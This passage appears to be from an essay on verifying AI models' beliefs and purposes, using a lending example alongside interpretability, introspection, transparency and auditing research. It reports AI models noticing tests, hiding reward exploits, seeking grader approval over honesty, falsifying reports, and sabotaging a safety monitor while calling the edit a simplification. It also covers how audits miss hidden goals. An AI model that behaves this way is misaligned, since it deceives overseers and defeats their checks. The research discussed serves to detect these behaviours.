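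How anyone could verify a belief depends on what beliefs are. On representational accounts, a belief is an internal state that stands for something. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that the state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide its behavior. The account must also allow for mistakes. If a bee sets off the state that flies set off in a frog's brain, we want to say that the frog has mistaken the bee for a fly, not that it has correctly detected a "fly or bee". The usual solution is to ask what evolution or training selected the state to detect. To verify a belief on this account, researchers have to find the state and show what it does.

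According to dispositional accounts, which Eric Schwitzgebel and others defend, believing something means being inclined to act, speak and think as if it were true. Someone who believes the ice is thin stays off it, warns other people, and is surprised when a skater gets across. A lender could test for this without looking inside its model, by checking whether the model that cites debts also flags a debt figure that looks wrong, advises applicants to pay their debts down, and treats them better once they have.

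Interpretative accounts go further, holding that a system believes something if attributing the belief is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version, and Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald suggest a similar approach to language models. On these accounts, there is no further fact about belief hidden behind the evidence, so the worry about access largely disappears. But two interpretations may fit the same letter equally well. "It believes the debts are too high" and "it is writing what lenders usually write" both predict a sentence about debts. To choose between them, the lender would have to look for cases in which they predict different things.

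### Looking for beliefs with a probe

Most of the experimental work assumes something like the representational account. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how researchers use probes to look for a representation of truth:

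1. They give the model short statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
2. They record the activations at one layer and label them "true" or "false".
3. They train the probe on the activations and labels, without giving it the statements.
4. They test whether the probe can label the activations from new statements.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

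P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and b is a constant. The further an activation lies in that direction, the higher the probability. If the probe does well on new statements, researchers infer that the model represents whether a statement is true.

In an early attempt to verify a model's beliefs, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that its success did not carry over to statements containing "not", so it wasn't tracking truth in general. Marks and Tegmark later got better results with larger models. They found a direction in the models' activations that separated true statements from false ones across several datasets, and by intervening on the activations they could make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger and colleagues think there are two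 such directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is negated.

Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present in a model's activations, and the model might not use it. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A probe can often detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers erased it from the activations, and the model became worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects.

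The lender faces the same problem. A probe might show that its model represents an applicant's debts as large, but a model that decided entirely by postcode could represent the debts just as clearly, since they are in the file. To test whether the debts led to the refusal, the lender would have to alter that representation and see whether the decision changed.

Millière and Buckner also describe a way of tracing errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If its activations wrongly encode the subject as plural, and changing them to encode "singular" corrects the verb, the error probably came from that misrepresentation. A lender could test a false letter in a similar way. Say the applicant owes only £400 and the letter cites high debts. If the activations also represent the debts as high, the model has probably made an honest mistake, but if they represent the debts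 as low, the letter looks insincere. This would be valuable evidence if the probe had found the right direction.

### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for treating a representation in a language model as a belief. As Friedman and Duede summarise them, they are:

- **Accuracy:** the representations are true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
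- **Coherence:** they fit together, so that a model does not represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** they occur across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model typically draws on them to produce its output.

Friedman and Duede think later experiments support accuracy and uniformity, at least in large models. Goldstein and Levinstein say the evidence on use is less clear. Marks and Tegmark showed that changing a model's activations can change what it does, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on the truth direction when it answers a question or assesses a file.

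The conditions may also be too permissive. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting a similar property, such as "widely believed by experts", because the two would give almost the same labels. Friedman and Duede mention research on models trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes suggest that these models track the board, but the results are very different if researchers classify the squares as "my turn" and "your turn" instead of black and white. The researchers' choice of concepts can therefore affect what they find.

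Their main worry is about what philosophers call acceptance. Michael Bratman uses the word to mean treating something as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A loan officer may accept the bank's rule that debts above half of a person's income are too high, while privately thinking that this applicant would repay. Acceptances guide behaviour, occur across topics and have to be fairly coherent, so they could meet much the same conditions as beliefs. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by how they change: beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Existing probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and it is unclear what training data would make them finer.

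Friedman and Duede conclude that internal evidence needs support from behaviour in a wide range of settings. In the loan case, a lender could give its model the same file several times, posing as a different person each time. It might first ask for a decision as itself, then ask as a debt adviser how worried the applicant should be, and then as a statistician for the odds of repayment. If the output describes the debts as "too high" only when the lender asks as itself, the model seems to have accepted a policy, and the letter would be more accurate if it cited that policy.

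Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about examining a model's internals. They admit that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but point out that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". In discussing whether models have desires, Friedman and Duede suggest that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

I think Friedman and Duede are right that nobody could identify a belief from a list of activations without knowing what those activations do in different situations. But behavioural evidence also has a weakness, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. They propose combining internal evidence with demanding tests of behaviour.

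### Can models report their own states?

If a model could reliably report its internal states, its reports would be evidence of what it believed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that an outsider could not easily learn. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model usually made better predictions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly just under half the time, compared with just under a third for GPT-4o, a stronger model trained to predict Llama's answers. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used more ordinary conversations and found no such advantage in the two models they compared this way.

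Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025. Lindsey first found the activation pattern for a concept, for example by comparing a model's activations for text in capital letters with those for the same text in lower case. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one.

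Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. It almost never reported an injected thought without an injection. Lindsey also checked that the injection did not simply make the model answer "yes" more often, by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The successes are unlikely to be guesses, because the model could have named a great many concepts. In the best cases, it reported the injection before writing anything that could have given the concept away.

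In another experiment, Lindsey put a word into the model's reply, such as "bread" in an answer about a crooked painting. When asked about the word, the model tended to say it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write "bread" and to make up a reason. This suggests that the model was checking its earlier activity in some way, not just rereading the conversation. The result also resembles choice blindness, since the model defended a word it had not chosen.

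*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports a similar 20 per cent success rate in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when the researchers reworded the question or asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70 per cent accuracy on a four-point scale where guessing would give 25 per cent.

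Models seem to have some access to their own states, but it is patchy and depends on how they are asked. A lender could not rely on a method that misses four cases in five. For a model, detecting a newly injected concept is also very different from knowing why it refused a loan. Even if the model's report of its reasons were wrong, it might still be sincere, as the reports of participants in the choice blindness experiments seem to have been.

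### Translating activations into words

Researchers can also bypass the model's own reports and try to translate its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces the average value of

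‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. The idea is that a description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation must contain a good deal of what was in it.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Early versions sometimes produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They measured success by comparing the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

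The verbaliser's output can suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model does not say so. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the verbaliser produced "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports such signs of suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding test and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

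Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check these readings against the model's actual belief, which they call unobservable. Instead, they checked them indirectly in three ways. They compared tests with real use, changed activations they associated with being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound more natural. The signs of awareness mostly rose and fell as expected, although some of the differences after rewriting the questions were small enough to be noise. They do not treat the percentages as measures of how strongly the model believes anything.

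Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the same results would appear if the activations tracked something other than a belief, such as how artificial the prompt looked. They also raise a more basic objection to the method. Suppose a description says that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that its role is to soften bad news. The part about the words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score, and a false account of the state's purpose might score just as well.

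Some evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's closely related system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was weak, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. They could check only claims about the text the model was reading. For example, if the verbaliser names a source when describing a passage on Korean history, a reader can check whether the passage mentions it, but nobody can check claims about the model's thinking in this way.

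The best evidence that the descriptions reveal something like a belief comes from an experiment in which Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, although its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbaliser's description so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and converted the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They see this as evidence of a latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally be a representation of the instructions. The experiment does show that the state meets the use condition, which most probes have not shown, but it cannot distinguish believing that even numbers are rewarded from accepting it for the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the model's behaviour changed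 with small details of the prompt.

They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. Šekrst and Geld point out that this advice works best in the cases where people need it least. When a model answers an English question in Russian, researchers can look for the cause in its training data, and in one case they found it. But researchers trying to find out whether a model is hiding a belief may have no independent record to consult.

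One way round this is to give a model a known hidden motive. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an autoencoder identified this motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools. The same kind of tool did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on ordinary behaviour.

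In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. The team considers tools that translate activations into text promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A lender might use a translation to decide what to test next, but should not treat it as proof that a letter is sincere.

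### How we verify what people believe

When a loan officer says that an applicant's debts are too high, we judge whether the officer believes it from their other decisions, what they say to colleagues, and what they would gain by lying. We do this without looking inside the officer's head, and we can be wrong. But a credible justification requires good grounds, not certainty. If verifying a belief meant ruling out every alternative, nobody could verify human beliefs either, and that standard would count against every justification anyone has ever given.

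Psychologists have also found that people's reports about themselves are only partly reliable. Šekrst and Geld cite Ericsson and Simon, who distinguished people's reports of what they were attending to during a task from their explanations of why they reached a decision. The reports of attention are generally more trustworthy. Šekrst and Geld also describe a version of the choice blindness experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface. Participants' reports drew on both internal evidence about their decision and misleading feedback from the experimenters, and the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that a language model may combine internal evidence and outside cues in a similar way.

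In some respects, a machine's beliefs should be easier to investigate than a person's. The lender can run the same file through the model a thousand times, without the model remembering earlier runs, and change one activation at a time, which it could not do with a loan officer.

Each of us knows from our own case that people have beliefs, and the officer's brain is much like ours. So when the officer says "I believe the debts are too high", we already have reason to think the officer has a belief to report. A language model learned to write such sentences from people who had beliefs, and might write them whether or not it had any. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of belief than a person's, and we have to rely more on its behaviour and activations.

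This is mostly a difference of degree. It would be a difference in kind if beliefs required something that machines cannot have. On Schwitzgebel's account, for instance, having a belief partly consists of being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, and a language model may have no conscious experiences. But representational and interpretative accounts do not generally require consciousness, and on those accounts more evidence of the right sort could show that a model believes what it writes.

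Nobody yet has that evidence for a sentence like "I refused because the debts are too high." The experiments so far concern simple facts, injected concepts and suspicions about being tested. For now, a lender can more easily show that its model is insincere than that it is sincere. If the model calls the debts too high in the letter but tells a debt adviser, on the same file, that they are easily manageable, the applicant has good reason to doubt the letter. If the two answers agree, the lender would still need many more such tests to establish that the model is sincere.

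## Does disclosing how a system works reveal its purpose?

An applicant who accepts that the lender's letter is sincere may still wonder why the lender scores people at all. The lender might want to lend only to people who can repay, or it might be looking for customers who will pay late and run up fees. A common answer is that the lender should publish its code, data and formulas. This would show how the system produces a score. It might also show what the score is for, depending on what the lender publishes and whose purpose we mean.

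### Process and rationale

Political theorists had already debated a version of this question about governments. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) uses a distinction from one of them, Jane Mansbridge. Transparency in process means revealing how a public body reached a decision, while transparency in rationale means revealing the reasons on which the decision rests. Mansbridge wanted less transparency in process and more transparency in rationale from elected representatives, because they need room to negotiate and think aloud.

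In a sketch from the comedy show *Little Britain*, an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." The claimant learns only the decision. de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht point out that turning the screen round to show an inscrutable algorithm would only make the scene more absurd. They think public bodies should usually justify the decision and say who is accountable for it. But their goal is perceived legitimacy, meaning the public accepts the decision as rightful, and a good rationalisation might achieve that just as well.

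The word "process" also covers more than computation. On their account, officials set the system's goals, programmers build it, and officials then use it. Publishing the source code leaves out the meetings in which officials chose the goals and the records of what they do with the results.

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency & Algorithmic Governance*, make a similar distinction in American administrative law. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what officials are doing, through open hearings and access to files. "Reasoned" transparency requires the government to explain why it acted, by applying principles to the evidence and showing why it rejected the alternatives. This explanation has little to do with motive. Coglianese and Lehr distinguish a sound policy explanation from a historian's account of why the government in fact adopted the policy.

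The minister who taxes sugary drinks for her husband's benefit could therefore fully meet the demand for reasoned transparency, because the case for the tax is sound. Her diary, which fishbowl transparency might make public, is more likely to reveal her motive. Reasoned transparency helps the public judge a decision's merit, but evidence of motive has to come from the process by which people made the decision. A scoring system's code records only how the system computes a number.

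### One score, two uses

Suppose a city publishes everything about a score that predicts whether someone will be arrested in the next two years, including the code, the data and this formula:

score = arrests in the past five years (at most 5) + 2 if under 25 + 3 if without a fixed address

Disclosing how a system works does not reveal its purpose, because the same code can serve different purposes. A 22-year-old with two arrests and no fixed address scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 on a formula that a city's housing office and the sheriff's office both use. The housing office runs it every month and offers a flat and a caseworker to everyone who scores 7 or more. The sheriff's office runs it on everyone its officers arrest, and keeps those who score 7 or more in jail until trial. Someone who had read every line of the code could not tell which office was using it.

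How good a reason is also depends on the purpose of the decision. Having no fixed address is an excellent reason to offer someone a flat, but a much more doubtful reason to lock them up. If the same model were used for both decisions, a feature attribution would give the missing address the same weight in each and would be equally faithful in each.

The two offices could also publish the rest of their software, including the line that prints an offer of housing or a detention order. That would show what each office does with the score, but not why the sheriff uses it to detain people. The sheriff's aim might be to protect the public or to fill a jail that earns money for each inmate.

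Code can provide circumstantial evidence of a purpose. A needless detention can make someone lose a job and months of freedom, which is much worse than wasting a little of a caseworker's time on a needless offer of a flat. An office that cared about this would probably require a higher score before detaining anyone. If the sheriff simply copied the housing office's cut-off of 7, we have some reason to doubt that anyone considered the harm to the people in jail. But we can infer this only because we already know how the sheriff uses the score. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) likewise hold that people need to know about both the tools themselves and how they are deployed.

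### What MYCIN could not explain

In the 1970s, the builders of early expert systems discovered that a system could consist of readable rules and still leave out the reasons for those rules. An expert system applies rules that programmers write after consulting specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could ask why, and the program would display the rule that required the fact.

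This facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's creator, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team then realised that showing the same rule in English would give a doctor "a partial justification" of the question.

MYCIN's explanations were only partial because its rules did not include the medical reasons for them. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display this rule, but could not add that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and leaves permanent stains. Another rule recommended two drugs together but did not include the fact that they reinforce each other against certain serious infections. The programmers had left such facts out because MYCIN could give the right advice without them.

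When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's explanations to teach medical students, he found that much of the knowledge behind the rules was missing. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes how little the explanations could do for a student as "completely surprising". Some of the missing knowledge was about strategy. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism, which kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Anyone could read the two conditions, but nothing in the rule explained their order. Clancey concluded in the same paper that people could support such rules only by appealing to deeper knowledge of disease.

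An expert who knows a rule's purpose can also judge when to break it. A doctor might give tetracycline to a six-year-old with a deadly infection that no other drug would treat, because saving the child's life matters more than preventing stained teeth. MYCIN could not work this out from the rule.

In the early 1980s, William Swartout built a program called XPLAIN that kept the missing reasons. Swartout did not write the medical adviser by hand. He gave XPLAIN a set of facts about the body and a set of general principles of treatment, and XPLAIN wrote the adviser from them. One part of an adviser on the heart drug digitalis came about roughly like this:

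1. The facts included that too much digitalis can set off a dangerous heart rhythm, and that high blood calcium can do the same.
2. A principle was to lower the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to its dangers.
3. XPLAIN combined these into an instruction to check the patient's calcium and lower the dose if it was high.
4. It kept a record of the facts and the principle it had used.

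If a doctor asked why the adviser needed information about calcium, XPLAIN could answer from this record. The answer was faithful, as few machine explanations are, because it gave the reasons that had produced the instruction. The facts behind those reasons could still be wrong.

Clancey later made more modest claims for such records. In the 1970s, the MYCIN team had thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead calls these explanations "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it. Clancey had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

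When people build a machine learning system, they choose the data, the type of model and the outcome it should predict, and they can explain those choices. But the training process determines how the model combines the inputs. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a system in which the third letter of a taxpayer's surname turns out to be useful for predicting fraud. No programmer chose to use that letter, so nobody could have recorded a reason for using it.

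### Four things called a system's purpose

People who ask what a machine-learning system is for may have any of four things in mind, and different evidence bears on each:

| Meaning of "purpose" | Example from lending | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's aim | Help lenders avoid loans that people cannot repay | Design documents, minutes and contracts |
| The training objective | Predict late payment with as little error as possible | Training code and data |
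| The goal the trained model has acquired | Write whatever letter its grader scores highly | Experiments on its behaviour |
| The deployer's use | Refuse likely late payers, or seek them out | Records of what the lender does with the scores |

Publishing the code is most helpful for the training objective. A lender's training code might tell the computer to make this total as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

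Here y is 1 if a past borrower fell behind on payments and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's probability that the borrower would fall behind. The total is small when the model gives high probabilities to people who fell behind and low ones to people who did not. A cautious lender would use this formula to decide whom to refuse, but a lender that makes its money from late fees could use the same formula and the same trained model to decide whom to send an offer.

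A trained model can also end up pursuing something other than its training objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. Publishing the objective, "collect the coin", would have misled anyone trying to predict what the program would do when the coin was somewhere else. The trained network contained what the program had learned, but as a long list of numbers that nobody can read a goal from.

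The city's risk score is too simple to have acquired a goal in this sense. The possibility matters for large models, especially language models that act on people's behalf.

### Publishing the aims as well

Owners could publish their aims directly. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose this partly because an explanation of a single decision takes it for granted that the factors it lists ought to count. Under their proposal, which they call design publicity, the owner would publish four things:

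- **Value transparency:** the goals the system pursues, the limits it respects, and why these are worth having.
- **Translation transparency:** how the designers turned those goals into something a computer can measure.
- **Performance transparency:** how well the system meets the goals, and how its owners tested this.
- **Consistency transparency:** proof that the owner applies the same system to everyone, and notice of any changes to it.

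How a goal is translated into a system matters because the same goal can lead to different systems. An airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing might count as lost everyone who brings in no revenue for a year. Or it might count only those who also take no flights, which would leave out people travelling on free tickets.

In the main example given by Loi and colleagues, the owners of a stadium install face recognition to keep out terrorists without disrupting matches too much. The vendor treats admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, and trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object to this, and they should. If one person in a crowd of 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that admits everyone makes one mistake and is 99.998 per cent accurate. A system that catches the terrorist but wrongly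 stops two fans makes two mistakes, so it scores worse. The owners' stated aim would have sounded fine on its own, but publishing how it was translated into a training objective lets outsiders see that the objective does not serve it.

Consistency needs separate proof because it depends on what people do with the system. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses lottery software to allocate a scarce treatment, but the person in charge bypasses it when the head physician's son needs the treatment. Even if the code were public and perfectly fair, reading it would not reveal the favour.

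They also think the designer and the deployer should have the same goals, because otherwise the system does not respond to the reasons of the people who are supposed to control it. On this view, the sheriff who uses the housing office's score cannot rely on the office's justification for it. The sheriff needs a separate statement of aims and evidence that the score serves them.

Loi and colleagues think it is enough, for such a statement to be believable, that owners declare their aims and expose themselves to criticism. They do not ask for proof. But a lender could declare that it wants to protect people from debts they cannot manage, and publish excellent figures on how well its model predicts late payment, when its real aim is to collect the fees. The figures would look the same either way, since both aims require accurate predictions.

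To tell the two aims apart, an auditor needs cases in which they lead to different decisions. One such case is an applicant who will probably pay late for years, with great hardship, but will eventually pay everything, including the fees. A lender with the declared aim would refuse or offer a smaller loan, while a lender that wanted the fees would welcome the application. If the lender's records show that it regularly rejects such applicants, it has given up money to follow its stated aim, which is much better evidence than the statement itself. The auditor should choose which records to examine, because the lender could leave out unfavourable ones. It also helps if the lender says in advance what result would count as failure, so that it cannot redefine the aim afterwards.

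### Testing for an acquired goal

Language models raise the same problem of two goals that usually lead to the same behaviour. When an automated grader scores a model's outputs in training, developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want. It may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one produce the same outputs. Even if the developer published the code, the grader and an honest statement of its own intentions, nobody could tell from them which kind of model it had.

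Asking the model is not much help, even apart from the fact that models often leave out what influenced them. In one transcript, a model faced with a conflict between users and a grader decided to side with the users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader without mentioning it in the prompt:

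1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

If R is the share of answers that have some feature, such as single quotation marks, the result is:

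gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model's choices favour the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

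Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run. The gaps between users and OpenAI's leadership, and between either of these and European law, changed comparatively little.

Nobody much minds which quotation marks a model uses, so they also tested honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then can finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise:

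| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who saw only the middle column of results, where the grader rewards honesty, would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The other copy shows that the late model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiment adds to disclosure by showing what the model does when the two goals conflict, which may never have happened in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

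The method also did fairly well when the answer was known. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a particular party, and the method usually identified the right one, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap on one coding feature was 86 points in one model, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points in the other, up from 2.

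The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and they do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's view of its grader. At the early snapshot, both copies broke their promises much less often than the original model, probably because all the documents were about honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. A small gap would be hard to interpret because the model might have ignored the documents, and even a large gap does not show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

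### Searching for a hidden goal

This kind of experiment works only if researchers already have two candidate goals to compare. An auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden goal without knowing what it is. Researchers practise for this situation by looking for secrets that others have trained into a model, as they did when testing tools that read internal activity.

Anthropic first set a challenge of this kind to teams of human researchers. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported how AI agents did on it. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools to read its internal activity. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate the agents'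 ability, because Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing them.

Searching the training data and using tools to read the system's internal activity were both key to finding its acquired goal. So disclosure can help reveal such a goal if it includes the training data and someone investigates further. A developer that published only its training code would have left out some of the most useful evidence.

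With success rates like these, failing to find a hidden goal is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit would find it 42 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still:

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6 per cent

The success rate also depends heavily on how the goal got into the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with its best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text.

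Results varied widely around that average. The same tool reached 86.6 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received only the simpler of two kinds of training against confessing. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the more robust training. Nobody knows which of these cases would be more like a goal that arose by accident.

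Audits work better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor used an automated agent and classified all five correctly within two hours. But the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among about 2,100 transcripts per model.

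In one of those transcripts, an employee asks a model to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. The model deletes the lists of warning signs that the monitor searches for, and reports that it has "simplified the risk detector" to save memory. The edit would save memory, so someone who saw only the change and the stated reason might have taken it for a clumsy repair. But the auditor had found other cases of the same model doing damage.

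## Must the stated reason be the one that moved the decision?

The model's edit damaged the safety monitor but also had a real benefit, and that benefit looked suspect as a justification only because something else seemed to have led to the edit. Some philosophers think such suspicions are usually irrelevant, because a good reason justifies a decision whether or not it helped produce it. Lawyers who write about judges have tended to disagree, although they don't quite require a judge's stated reason to be the one that moved the decision.

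### The case for good reasons alone

Babic and colleagues make the fullest case that motives don't matter. Someone who asks a lender or a hospital to explain a decision expects to hear the motivating reason. Methods such as LIME and SHAP seem to give that reason but can't, because the simplified model they build afterwards did not produce the output. Nor does that model give a good normative reason, because it is chosen as the best approximation, without regard to morality. People who later learn that their explanation was unfaithful may lose confidence in the whole system. A justification offers only normative reasons, which people can work out by moral argument without examining how the model works.

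The attack on explanations is a little too sweeping, since a counterfactual test can show that an applicant's debts affected a score. But the claim about justification does not depend on that attack. If a hospital uses a model to estimate when patients will die, even a perfect account of how the model reached its estimate would not help the hospital decide whether to tell a patient. Doctors also prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe regulators care about safety.

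Babic and colleagues are right that transparency doesn't make their organ rule, which penalises drivers of red sports cars, any more acceptable. But the rule also shows why people want transparency, since they can object to it because they can read it. If the rule were hidden, a patient moved down the queue because of a car would look like any other patient with a middling place, and a hospital could find a respectable reason for almost any place.

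The paper's main analogy is with appeals in the American federal courts. An appeal judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and does not reassess whether a witness was believable. She asks whether the ruling contains legal errors and whether its reasons are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too ready to believe the police, but her suspicion makes no legal difference. Babic and colleagues find this sensible because several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result and because judges may not know what moved them. If a court must decide whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands, an argument about the history of navigation is equally strong whether or not the judge wants to protect wetlands.

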